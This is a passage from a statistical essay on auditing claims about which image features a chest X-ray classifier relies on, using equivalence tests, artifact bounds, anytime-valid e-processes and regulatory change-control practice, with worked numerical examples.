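For years, the standard analysis was the power approach, as Schuirmann (1987) called it in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. A generic drug passed if its difference from the original was not significant at the 5 percent level and the study had an estimated power of at least 80 percent to detect a difference large enough to matter. The power requirement kept the smallest studies from passing, but the rule still gave strange results.

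Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, gave an example of a small study, with about 12 volunteers, in which differences of up to 20 units are acceptable. If the estimated difference is 10 and its standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the generic passes. If the standard error is only 2, the same difference is significant and the generic fails, even though the more precise study makes a difference of 20 much less plausible. Under TOST, the generic correctly fails in the first case and passes in the second.

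The power approach also had no fixed false-pass rate. Many users thought the rate was 5 percent, the level of the significance test, and others thought it was 20 percent, which is 100 percent minus the required power. Schuirmann calculated that the maximum rate was about 6 percent in the small study and nearly 12 percent with about 100 volunteers, and that it would approach 20 percent as studies grew. In very precise studies the rate fell to almost zero, but acceptable generics whose true difference was a little over half the limit also had almost no chance of passing.

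At some levels of precision, the power approach passes more acceptable products near the limit than TOST does. Schuirmann showed that it does so only by allowing a higher false-pass rate. At the same false-pass rate, TOST performs as well or better at every true difference.

TOST rarely passes anything when the data are imprecise. In a fairly insensitive study, two identical products had slightly less than a 25 percent chance of passing. The statisticians Hauck and Anderson had proposed a more powerful test that uses the difference between the two one-sided p-values. If those p-values are 0.44 and 0.40, their test gives a p-value of 0.04, even though the study has failed to exclude a large difference in either direction. Schuirmann objected that an inadequate study should have no chance of establishing equivalence, though he thought a compromise between the methods might turn out best. His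 objection is decisive for an audit in which the developer bears the burden of proof, because the developer can usually test more films.

FDA adopted TOST over several years. According to Pharmacy Times' *Debunking a Common Pharmacy Myth*, it dropped its earlier rules in 1986 amid public concern about generics. A task force then reviewed the issues raised at a hearing that September. Citeline's *FDA STANDARD OF 20 ADEQUATE TO ASSURE BIOEQUIVALENCE OF GENERICS* reports that the task force kept the existing 20 percent limit and favoured the 90 percent interval from TOST as the best available method. According to FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), the agency recommended that method in July 1992. A final revision replaced the 2001 guidance in May 2026.

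Under the 1992 rule, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's must lie between 80 and 125 percent. These limits are symmetric as ratios. If the generic delivers 80 percent as much as the original, the original delivers 125 percent as much as the generic. The natural logarithms of the limits are −0.223 and 0.223.

In practice, a generic drug's average has to be much closer to the original's than the 20 or 25 percent difference people often think the rule allows, because the whole confidence interval must fit between 80 and 125 percent. A ratio of 95 percent with an interval from 88 to 103 passes, while a ratio of 90 percent with an interval from 79 to 103 fails because the interval extends below 80.

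### Allowing for the artifact

Blood concentrations are a fairly direct measure of what a drug company wants to know. An auditor, however, estimates D = R + A, the sum of the reliance and an artifact. Ordinary TOST would show only that D is small, which could be true even if the artifact were offsetting the reliance.

The artifact bound, a, corrects for this. As in the calculation of the best cut-off, D can be as small as m − a when the claim is false, so the auditor has to show that D is smaller than that in either direction. After rearranging, the rule for a non-reliance claim is to pass it if

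|estimate| + 1.645 × standard error + a < m.

For a reliance claim, such as the claim that the classifier reads the lungs, the danger is an artifact that adds to the effect. The claim passes if

estimate − 1.645 × standard error − a > m.

The margin in the second rule is the smallest reliance that would justify the claim, and it will usually be larger than the margin for the marker. Both rules limit false passes to 5 percent, provided that the artifact does not exceed a. For a different false-pass rate, the auditor changes the multiplier, for example to 1.89 for 2.9 percent or 2.33 for 1 percent.

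Suppose m is 0.05 and 400 films give an estimate of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.01. With a = 0.02, the sum in the first rule is 0.005 + 0.016 + 0.02 = 0.041, and the non-reliance claim passes. Raising a to 0.03 makes the sum 0.051, and the claim fails on the same data.

The artifact bound also determines how many films the auditor needs. If the classifier ignores the marker and no artifact remains after the controls, 80 percent power requires

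n = [(1.645 + 1.282) × standard deviation / (m − a)]².

The 1.282 appears because a true claim can fail at either end of the interval, which leaves 10 percent for each. The FDA recommends the same combination of at least 80 percent power and a 5 percent error rate in its 2022 draft bioequivalence guidance. The table uses m = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The last column shows the results if an artifact of 0.01 remains.

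| Artifact bound a | Films needed, no artifact left | Films needed, artifact of 0.01 left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | Ruled out by the bound |
| 0.01 | 215 | 280 |
| 0.02 | 381 | 620 |
| 0.03 | 857 | 2,474 |
| 0.04 | 3,426 | No number is enough |
| 0.05 or more | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Raising a from 0 to 0.02 nearly triples the number of films needed, and raising it to 0.04 multiplies the number by 25. The last column is safer for planning because controls seldom remove the artifact completely. Slight reliance on the marker increases the number of films in the same way, so testing a classifier with a reliance of 0.01 takes about as many films as testing one with a leftover artifact of 0.01.

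A reliance claim often takes fewer films to establish because the effect is larger. If the classifier's true reliance on the lungs is 0.20, the margin is 0.10 and a is 0.05, about 99 films give 80 percent power when no artifact remains. The auditor could tolerate a much worse artifact at the lungs than at the marker.

### Where the margin comes from

The formulas take the margin m as given. Schuirmann wrote that the limits should be set by experts in medicine and drug formulation, "not by the statistician!" The FDA describes its limits of 80 to 125 percent as a clinical judgement that a product outside them should not reach the market. For the chest classifier, the margin should come from the radiologists and hospital managers who will act on its output. They can base it on harm, on natural variation or on a share of a known effect.

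The most direct basis for choosing the margin, m, is harm. Suppose a hospital moves films with a predicted probability above 0.50 to the front of the queue, and 300 of every 10,000 films score between 0.50 and 0.55. If a change of marker lowered every output by 0.05, those 300 films would no longer be moved forward. If only 60 films score between 0.50 and 0.51 and the hospital can tolerate 60 changed decisions, m should be 0.01. With that margin, a standard deviation of 0.2 and an artifact bound of 0.005, the test needs about 13,700 films.

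This calculation assumes that the marker shifts every film equally. An average change of 0.01 could also be a change of 0.10 on a tenth of the films, which might alter more or fewer decisions depending on which films change. The usual criterion for bioequivalence has a similar gap because it compares only averages. FDA's 2001 guidance introduced two alternatives that also compare how much the products vary, but by 2022 regulators had stopped using one and applied the other mainly to laboratory tests. An auditor can more simply set the margin on the share of decisions that change and measure that share directly, with an artifact bound on the same scale.

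Natural variation can help set the margin when nobody can say how much change is harmful. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) faced this problem with genetically modified crops. A crop has dozens of measurable components, and EFSA notes in its *Scientific Opinion on Statistical considerations for the safety evaluation of GMOs* (2010) that fixed equivalence limits "have almost never been established". It therefore recommended growing ordinary commercial varieties in the same field trials as the modified crop and estimating the limits from the differences among them. The protein content of a modified maize plant is unlikely to be dangerous if it falls within the range of maize that people already eat.

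For the classifier, the auditor could X-ray some volunteers twice, a few minutes apart, or use repeat films that a hospital already has. If the output typically differs by 0.02 between two films of the same patient, a margin of 0.02 would allow the marker to matter no more than retaking the film. But differences between repeat films are mostly random and tend to cancel out over many patients, whereas a marker can shift the output in the same direction for every film from one hospital. A margin based on variation also favors erratic classifiers, since the noisier the output, the more the classifier may rely on the marker.

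Drug regulators accept a version of the second drawback, with restrictions. For some highly variable drugs, the FDA lets the limits widen with the original product's variability, because two doses of the original can differ just as much. It is stricter about drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in dose can cause serious harm. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that under the 2022 draft such drugs should pass both a test scaled to the original's variability and the ordinary limits of 80 to 125 percent. An auditor can likewise use natural variation to tighten a margin based on harm, but not to loosen it.

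The third basis, a share of a known effect, resembles the M2 margin for non-inferiority trials, which preserves part of an existing drug's benefit. If replacing diseased lungs with clear ones lowers the output by 0.50, the parties might agree that the marker should matter no more than a tenth as much, which gives a margin of 0.05. The effect of the lungs is an estimate, so a cautious auditor uses the lower end of its range. If an artifact could account for 0.10 of the 0.50, the margin falls to 0.04. A share is easy to explain, but choosing a tenth over a fifth still needs a reason, usually one about harm.

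Whatever its basis, the margin shouldn't depend on what the test can achieve. If the hospital needs m = 0.02 and the artifact bound is 0.03, raising the margin to 0.07 makes the claim testable, but passing the test would no longer show that the hospital's requirement is met. The auditor should look for an alteration with a smaller artifact, or report that the available methods can't establish the claim.

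### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

Any claim of non-reliance passes if the margin is wide enough. Suppose that 100 films give an estimate of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02, and a is 0.02. The sum in the pass rule is 0.133, so a developer who has seen the result can pass by claiming that the margin was always 0.14. The auditor should record the margin and the reasons for it before anyone runs the test. The auditor can also record a rule instead of a number. EFSA's limits, for example, are calculated from the trial's own data by a procedure fixed beforehand.

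A more respectable practice is to set no margin and report the smallest one at which the claim would pass. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of whether language models can tell that someone has interfered with their computation. Ferrara altered the internal activations of eight models with downloadable weights and asked them whether anything had changed. The models also answered in sham runs, where Ferrara altered nothing. The outcome was the AUC, here the probability that a model's report ranks an altered run above a sham one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

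In the largest experiment, which covered two of the models and 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUC was about 50.07 percent. Ferrara ran TOST in reverse to find the tightest margin the data supported at each significance level.

| Margin around 50 percent, in percentage points | Can the data exclude a larger effect? |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | Yes, p < 0.0001 |
| 0.125 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| 0.11 | Yes, p < 0.05 |
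| 0.10 | No, p = 0.081 |

Ferrara uses this approach so that the researcher doesn't choose the margin. It is statistically sound. The smallest passing margin is an upper confidence limit on the size of the effect, and at the 5 percent level it falls below the true size at most 5 percent of the time, even though it comes from the data. But it doesn't show whether an effect of that size matters. Ferrara argues separately that no monitoring scheme could use a signal that orders one extra case correctly in a thousand. The argument came after the result, but this matters little here, since an effect ten times as large would still be hard to call useful. The same reasoning would have deserved suspicion if the limit had been 5 points.

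A bigger concern is that the limit leaves out uncertainty about how to treat unreadable answers. Ferrara dropped the pairs that contained them, but counting those answers as no evidence of detection would have been equally defensible. That change moves the pooled value of d′, a measure of how much more often the models report a change after a real alteration than after a sham one, from 0.0039 to −0.122, a shift about 32 times the size of the original estimate. Ferrara reports this and notes that a negative value gives no support to the idea that models can detect the interference. But the margin of 0.11 points allows only for sampling error. An audit's pass rule should include this kind of uncertainty alongside a, and here it would be far larger than the sampling error.

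The study also included a positive control, a model that Ferrara had trained to report such alterations. The model answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. This shows that the method can detect a very strong effect, but not that it can detect one near a tenth of a percentage point. A result for one output also may not hold for another. One of the eight models always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham. An equivalence test on its answers alone would have missed this difference.

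An auditor can report both the verdict at the agreed margin and the smallest margin at which the claim passes. If a claim passes at the agreed margin of 0.05 and the smallest passing margin is 0.041, a second hospital that needs 0.03 can see that the audit isn't enough for its purposes.

### Testing for a difference and for equivalence together

Ferrara's main result was significant on both the difference test and the equivalence test. The 95 percent interval for d′ ran from 0.0017 to 0.0062, which excludes zero, and the equivalence test showed that the effect was tiny. These findings are compatible because an effect can be nonzero and still small enough to pass an equivalence test.

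EFSA's approach to genetically modified crops uses both a difference test and an equivalence test. The difference test compares the modified crop with a closely related conventional one, and any significant difference is examined further as a possible hazard. The equivalence test compares the modified crop with the range of commercial varieties. EFSA refers to the two as proof of hazard and proof of safety. If only the difference test were used, a company that ran a poor field trial would find few differences, and its crop would appear safe. EFSA has required both tests since 2011, according to Van Der Voet and Paoletti in *Equivalence Testing Approaches in Genetically Modified Organism Risk Assessment*. They attribute some of the published criticism to misunderstandings and some of the debate to different views of which question the tests should answer.

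In an explanation audit, both tests can use the same comparison film and the same range for R, which extends 1.645 standard errors plus a on each side of the estimate. A range that excludes zero shows some reliance, and a range that lies between −m and m shows equivalence. The examples use m = 0.05 and a = 0.01.

| Films | Estimate | Range for R | Some reliance shown? | Reliance below m shown? | Finding |
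|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.01 | −0.016 to 0.036 | No | Yes | Any reliance is too small to matter |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.017 to 0.043 | Yes | Yes | The classifier uses the marker, but too little to matter |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.064 to 0.116 | Yes | No | The classifier relies on the marker too much |
| 25 | 0.02 | −0.056 to 0.096 | No | No | Inconclusive |

The non-reliance claim passes in the first two rows. In the second row, the classifier uses the marker slightly, so a developer who said that it "ignores" the marker should correct the wording.

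The third row refutes the claim only because its whole range is above 0.05. If the estimate had been 0.05, the range would have run from 0.024 to 0.076. The test would then have shown some reliance but not whether it exceeded the margin, so the claim would have remained unproved.

A difference test alone would return "no significant difference" for both the first and last rows. Only the last row is inconclusive, and that result counts against whoever bears the burden of proof.

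The range also shows what to do about an inconclusive result. In the last row, sampling error accounts for 0.066 of the 0.076 on each side and the artifact bound for 0.01, so testing more films is likely to resolve it. If the bound had been 0.06, larger than the margin, the developer would have needed a better alteration or better controls before testing more films.

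## Keeping the verdict valid when tests are repeated or the data change

A developer whose claim comes back inconclusive will want to test again, with more films, another alteration or a retrained classifier. That is often the right thing to do, but every new test gives a false claim another chance to pass. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of a false result, the chance of at least one is

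1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A sound verdict can also go out of date, because the hospital buys a new scanner or the developer updates the model.

### Trying until something passes

A developer might test 20 regions of the chest film and report whichever one passes as the part the classifier uses. Or it might keep one claim and test it with a black rectangle, a blur and a marker swap. Tests that share films tend to err together, so the inflated error rate is usually below 64 percent, but an auditor who sees only the successful test can't tell how far below.

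The first remedy is to fix the test plan in advance and record every attempt. Under the PIC/S draft on AI in medicine factories, manufacturers must write down every step of a test and get the plan approved before they start. They must also justify leaving out any test data and record how many times they use each test set. For an explanation audit, the record would list every alteration, region and model version the developer tried, including the failures.

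The auditor can then correct for the number of attempts with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each of 20 tests runs at 0.25 percent, and the total error rate stays at or below 5 percent regardless of how the tests are related. The stricter tests need more films. With a margin of 0.05, an artifact bound of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, each test needs 743 films instead of 381 for 80 percent power. This power allows a true claim a 10 percent chance of failing at each end of the interval. The correction accounts only for sampling error and does not protect against a wrong artifact bound.

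When nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the auditor can allow a 2.5 percent chance of error on the first, 1.25 percent on the second, and keep halving it after that, so the total never exceeds 5 percent. This matters most for retraining. If a developer submits 20 retrained versions that all still rely on the marker, and each has a 2.9 percent chance of passing on fresh films, the chance that at least one passes is 44 percent. An audit fee also deters developers less when retries are cheap.

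No correction is necessary when the developer has to pass every test. Suppose the claim is that reliance is below the margin at each of five hospitals. If the claim is false, reliance is too high in at least one hospital, and the developer has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test there. But true claims fail more often. With 80 percent power at each hospital, a true claim passes all five tests only 33 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent requires about 96 percent power at each hospital, or a 2.2 percent chance of failing at each end of the interval. With the same margin, artifact bound and standard deviation as before, that takes about 600 films per hospital.

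*Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes another exception, from drug trials. A sponsor can test whether a new drug is not much worse than the old one and then whether it is better, using one confidence interval and no correction. An auditor can likewise test the marker claim at a margin of 0.05 and then at 0.03. Both verdicts come from the same range for R, so either can be a false pass only if that range misses the true value.

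### Tests that stay valid whenever they stop

Repeated testing is harder to notice when a tester looks at the results as they come in and decides whether to stop. Suppose a tester checks an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 percent level after each of five equal batches of films and stops at the first significant result. The tester will reject a true null about 14 percent of the time, and with unlimited checking will eventually reject it. Ramdas and Wang link much of the recent reproducibility crisis in science to the misuse of p-values in such settings.

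An e-process avoids the problem. It extends the e-value, the statistic behind the contracts that cap a company's profit, to data that arrive one observation at a time. The easiest way to understand it is as a gambler's wealth. Suppose the developer claims that replacing the marker changes the classifier's decision on fewer than 10 percent of films. The null is that it changes at least 10 percent. The auditor starts with $1 and bets against the null on one randomly chosen film after another, guessing that the true figure is 2 percent. Each film multiplies the money by a likelihood ratio:

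decision unchanged: 0.98/0.90 = 1.089

decision changed: 0.02/0.10 = 0.2.

If the true share is exactly 10 percent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, and if the share is higher, the average is below 1. So under the null, the auditor can't expect to make money, whatever stopping rule they use. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because otherwise an auditor who stopped at $20 would expect to finish with more than $1. The auditor rejects the null when the money reaches 1/α, which is $20 at the 5 percent level.

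If no decision changes, the money reaches $20 after 36 films. A test with its sample size fixed in advance would need 29, so the freedom to stop at any time requires seven more films here. One changed decision cancels the gains from about 19 unchanged ones. The artifact bound is easy to include. If the alteration itself changes up to 3 percent of decisions, it could hide that much reliance, so the auditor bets against 7 percent instead of 10, and the shortest possible test grows from 36 films to 58.

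The auditor can also spread the bet over several alterations, for example by putting 25 cents on each of four and rejecting when the total reaches $20. The total is still a valid e-process even if all four tests use the same films, because no bet is expected to grow under the null. But spreading the bet doesn't protect against moving the margin after seeing the results.

### An audit with two opposing nulls

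The bet above needs films drawn at random. Many testers prefer to hunt for trouble, choosing each case in light of the last result. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what a tester can conclude from such a hunt. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs, making up at least a share ε of the total, on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. They then set up two "dueling" nulls:

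- The model's null is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find one. More exactly, from some point within the first m cases onwards, every group the strategy selects scores below q.

An auditor who rejects the model's null has found a failure. Rejecting the auditor's null means the system has passed this audit, and rejecting neither leaves the result inconclusive.

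The auditor bets against both nulls. Suppose q is 85 percent accuracy. The auditor might bet against the model's null by guessing that answers for a suspect group are right only half the time. Each wrong answer then multiplies the money by 0.50/0.15 = 3.3, and three in a row take it past $20. The auditor might bet against the auditor's null by guessing 95 percent accuracy. Each right answer then multiplies the money by only 0.95/0.85 = 1.12, so passing takes at least 27 right answers in a row. This second bet also can't start before case m. Zhou and colleagues prove that until then no valid test has power above its error rate, because the strategy might still find a failure with its next choice.

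Their main theorem shows that the two nulls can't both be true, because the strategy can settle on failing groups only if a failing group exists. Guaranteeing that one of them is true requires a strong enough auditor, a condition Zhou and colleagues call asymptotic consistency. It requires that whenever a failure mode exists, the performance of the groups the strategy selects converges to a value below q. Under that condition, as m grows without limit, exactly one null is true, and passing the audit means that the system has no failure mode. With a weak strategy, passing means only that this auditor didn't find one. The error rate needs no correction for running two tests, because at most one of the nulls can be true.

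Random sampling with a good enough prediction model satisfies the condition, but the theorem describes a limit, and Zhou and colleagues set m at 40 in their main experiments. One experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated system that was weak in chemistry. Their adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after every answer to predict where the next mistakes would be. It detected the weakness far more often than two auditors whose sampling plan was fixed beforehand. Those two often rejected the auditor's null, so the defective system passed. An auditor given the weak group in advance needed only 15 to 25 questions.

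The second experiment used real errors, made by a language model that had extracted facts such as housing problems from 81 clinical notes, in 28 categories. The model agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in the worst category. With q at 83 percent, 11 categories fell short. The adaptive auditor wasn't given each category's accuracy, but it came to sample the less accurate ones more often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). These experiments used only automated auditors, so they don't show how well the method works when human experts choose the cases.

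### Applying the method to explanations

Zhou and colleagues built their method for performance failures, where a tester can score each answer against the correct one. An auditor can't score reliance so directly, but for the marker, the auditor could give a film a 1 if the decision stays the same when the marker changes and a 0 if it doesn't. A failure mode would then be a group of at least 5 percent of films in which changing the marker changes at least 10 percent of decisions.

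An adaptive auditor looks for films on which decisions change, so it will find the ones where the artifact is largest. The bound on the artifact must therefore hold in every group the auditor might select, not just on average, and this takes many more negative controls. With a bound of 3 percentage points, the auditor should declare a failure only if more than 13 percent of a group's decisions change, and a pass only if fewer than 7 percent do. If the worst group's rate is between these thresholds, the audit can stay inconclusive however long it runs, even with a perfect strategy.

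The strategy also needs a positive control. The developer could train a copy of the classifier to use the marker only on films taken at the bedside with a portable machine. If the auditor's strategy doesn't find those films, the product's pass is weak evidence. The developer shouldn't choose the strategy, because a weak one favours the developer.

### When the films change

An explanation can become false without any change to the classifier. Suppose reliance on the marker is 0.02 for ordinary films and 0.12 for portable ones. At a hospital where a tenth of films are portable, the average is 0.03, which is below a margin of 0.05. At one where half are portable, the average is 0.07, which is above it. If the auditor reports the two types separately, a second hospital can work out its own average from its own mix, provided the audit covered its markers and scanners.

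The artifact bound may fail too. In the earlier example of a pass, the sum in the pass rule was 0.041, of which the artifact bound made up 0.02. Suppose the second hospital's films are brighter, so a black rectangle stands out more, and the negative controls there support a bound no tighter than 0.035. The sum rises to 0.056, and the claim is unproved at the second hospital even though the measured change is the same. An auditor who carried over the old bound would be assuming constancy, as drug sponsors do when they rely on old placebo trials.

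For this reason, the negative controls are the first tests to repeat at a new hospital. They require a few hundred local films but no diagnoses or retraining.

Under the PIC/S draft, a manufacturer must evaluate any change to the model, the system around it or the objects it inspects, and must fully justify a decision not to retest. It must also monitor whether incoming data still resemble the data that the model was tested for. A hospital could apply the same rules to an explanation by tracking three things:

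- the mix of scanners, markers and film types, compared with the mix in the audit
- the classifier's output on a fixed set of stored films, which shows whether someone has changed the software
- the effect of marker swaps and negative controls on a sample of recent films.

Accuracy is worth tracking for other reasons, but it can stay high while a shortcut remains in use.

Regular monitoring is a form of repeated testing. A hospital that runs a test at the 5 percent level every month has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An e-process keeps that chance at 5 percent however long the monitoring lasts, but it can be slow to detect a late change. For example, if the hospital bets that the marker changes 15 percent of decisions and not 10, then 100 films in which the marker changes no decision shrink its $1 to a third of a cent. Zhou and colleagues faced a similar delay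 while their auditor was learning, and they divided the stake among many possible starting points. A hospital can divide its stake among possible starting dates, so that some money is always left to bet on a recent change.

### Who bears the burden after a change

After a pass, the burden of proof falls on later challengers, but a change to the model or the films takes away some of the evidence that justified this. In the earlier cost calculation, a false pass cost ten times as much as a false rejection, and a claim that had passed had about a 2 percent chance of being false. Let r be the chance that the change has made a true claim false. The chance that the claim is now false is then

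0.02 + 0.98r.

The burden returns to the developer when k, the ratio of expected costs, rises above 1. With these costs, this happens when the claim has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being false, or when r is above about 7 percent. Retraining the classifier will usually push r above that level, but a new user interface won't. The value of r is a judgement, but when a false pass is costly, a fairly small doubt is enough to return the burden to the developer.

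| Event | First step | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the classifier | Full audit, with new positive-control copies | Developer |
| The hospital retrains it on its own films | Full audit of that version | Hospital, if it repeats the claim |
| The hospital adds a scanner or marker that the audit didn't cover | Negative controls and marker swaps on the new films | Whoever says that the claim covers them |
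| Monitoring raises an alarm | Marker swap on fresh films | Developer |
| An outsider objects, and nothing has changed | Test with a different alteration | The outsider |

### Change control plans

Device regulators have had to decide how much a company must prove again after each software update. Since a new application for every update would be slow, American law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the plan should contain for AI devices. FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, and that version is current.

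A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol includes acceptance criteria that the manufacturer fixes in advance. If an update meets them, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the guidance is nonbinding, and the exemption applies only if the device remains safe and effective. If an update fails the criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

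The burden of proof therefore stays with the manufacturer, but FDA judges the test before the results exist and the manufacturer applies it afterwards. That arrangement would suit explanations. A developer and a hospital could agree in advance on the margin, the alterations, the controls and the reserved films for every future version. An update that failed this test but passed the performance tests could still be sold, without the claim about the marker.

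In its guidance, FDA allows a manufacturer to repeat a failed test if the manufacturer traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. FDA also asks manufacturers who reuse test data to explain how they will keep developers from learning too much about those data. An auditor should count every rerun as an attempt and hold back some new films for each version.

Rules for monitoring devices after sale are less settled. FDA expects manufacturers with a change control plan to track safety and performance as they release updates. In January 2025, it published broader draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, including monitoring. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that FDA's device centre planned to finalise this guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.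 In August 2026, FDA also asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI. Other countries may adopt similar change control plans. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes new guidance from an international forum of device regulators that aims to harmonise the rules for software.

### How small declines add up

If a developer compares each update only with the version before it, small losses can add up, as they can across a series of cleared devices. Schumi and Wittes call this "biocreep" in drugs and "technocreep" in devices, and warn that if the margins are too wide, the last drug in such a series may be worse than a placebo.

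Suppose the original classifier's reliance on the marker is 0.02, the limit for the claim is 0.05, and an update passes if it adds less than 0.015. To keep the table simple, suppose also that the auditor can measure reliance exactly.

| Version | Reliance | Added since the last version | Added since the original | Below the 0.05 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | – | – | Yes |
| Update 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
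| Update 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Update 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | No |
| Update 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | No |

Every update passes when compared only with the last version, but the second update already fails when compared with the original. FDA recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the last modified version. Comparing with the last version is useful because an update can undo an earlier improvement and still be no worse than the original.

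For explanations, the auditor should also test each version against the limit itself. If the original's reliance had been 0.04, an update that added 0.012 would pass both comparisons and still exceed 0.05. Comparing versions on the same altered films cancels out any artifact common to both. But if the developer has trained the new version on films with black rectangles, the artifact will differ between the two, and the measured change may fall even if reliance has not.

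FDA's clearance rules also prevent some of this decline. A company claiming that its device is equivalent to one with a change control plan must compare it with the version from before any changes under the plan. But once FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, new devices can be compared with that version, and the chain can start again from there.

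## A complete audit worked through with numbers

Suppose a hospital asks an independent auditor to check the developer's claims that the X-ray classifier does not use the hospital marker and that it bases its predictions on the lungs. The audit and its figures are invented, but researchers have found real X-ray classifiers that rely on hospital markers.

### Hospital cues in real classifiers

Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia classifier uses the hospital as a clue when the hospital helps predict pneumonia. They built training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 percent while changing the rate at each hospital. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the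 AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The classifier had learned to predict pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital.

The best evidence about the marker itself comes from the swaps by DeGrave and colleagues. In one pair of films, giving the COVID-positive film the other film's marker lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63, enough to reduce a probability of 0.80 to 0.014. None of 1,000 swaps of random patches lowered them as much. The opposite swap raised the log-odds by 13.85, although four of the 1,000 random patches raised them more. Random patches can include diseased lung or other hospital cues, so they aren't clean negative controls.

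Later work suggests that films still carry cues to their hospital after the marker is removed. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that COVID-19 classifiers learned cues specific to the data source even from films cropped to the lungs. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs of a shortcut in a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. But the films from one make of scanner had an "R" in the corner, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the cue was the letter or the scanner.

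Deletion tests also remain ambiguous. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a model that identifies the direction a film was taken from. The model lost accuracy when the researchers removed the text from the films, while models trained on films without text did well regardless of the removal method. The loss could mean that the first model relied on the text, or it could be an artifact of removing it.

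Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, observed an artifact of this kind in a model's attention heads, the components that determine how much weight the model gives to each patch of an image. In 62 percent of 200 chest films, one head gave the top-left corner, where the text usually was, more than twice as much attention as the centre. Covering the text with flat grey increased the attention to the corner, because the grey patch stood out. Filling the area with texture from its surroundings reduced the attention in 79 percent of films. The model had learned from everyday photographs, not X-rays, so the results show that corner text attracts attention but not that a diagnosis depends on it.

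Heat maps cannot replace an audit. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) examines two networks trained on NIH chest X-rays, with 303,768 decisions by each at the NIH, at Stanford and in Hanoi. The heat maps for wrong findings were usually as concentrated on the chest as those for correct findings. For one network, a warning system tuned at the NIH that combined the heat maps with the network's confidence did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone.

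### The test plan

Before running the classifier, the auditor and the developer agree on the following.

- The films are 400 ordinary ones from one hospital for the marker, and 400 from patients with pneumonia at the same hospital for the lungs. Each film comes from a different patient.
- The marker claim is that average reliance is between −0.05 and 0.05. A shift of 0.05 would change the priority of about 300 films in 10,000, which is the most the hospital will accept.
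- The lung claim is that average reliance is at least 0.10.
- The developer bears the burden of proof for both claims, because the hospital will rely on them for new patients.
- The false-pass rate is 5 percent for each claim.

The auditor also chooses 39 control patches for each film in advance, each matched to the marker in size, shape and brightness. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses mirrored, shifted and corner regions as controls, and an auditor could use similar positions as long as none of them contains another marker.

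### The marker claim

Painting over the marker lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia by an average of 0.040, with a standard error of 0.010. An auditor who tested the usual null of no effect would calculate

z = 0.040 / 0.010 = 4,

which gives a p-value of about 0.00006, and would report that the classifier relies on the marker. That conclusion is wrong, because equal patches elsewhere lower the probability by 0.030. Most of the fall comes from painting on the film.

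The auditor subtracts the average control fall from the marker fall on each film. The average difference is 0.010, with a standard error of 0.008. The standard error must be calculated from these film-by-film differences, because a film that reacts strongly to one patch tends to react strongly to the others.

The auditor next sets the artifact bound, a. The 39 control patches give average falls between 0.018 and 0.043, all within 0.013 of their mean. The developer also supplies three copies of the classifier trained on films with shuffled markers, whose reliance should be close to zero. The same test on these copies gives corrected changes of up to 0.015 in either direction. The auditor takes the larger of the two figures, so a = 0.015.

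Under the pass rule for a non-reliance claim, the upper limit for reliance is

0.010 + 1.645 × 0.008 + 0.015 = 0.038.

The upper limit is below 0.05 and the lower limit of −0.018 is above −0.05, so the claim passes if the positive control works. It would also pass at the stricter false-pass rate of 0.7 percent, where the upper limit is 0.045.

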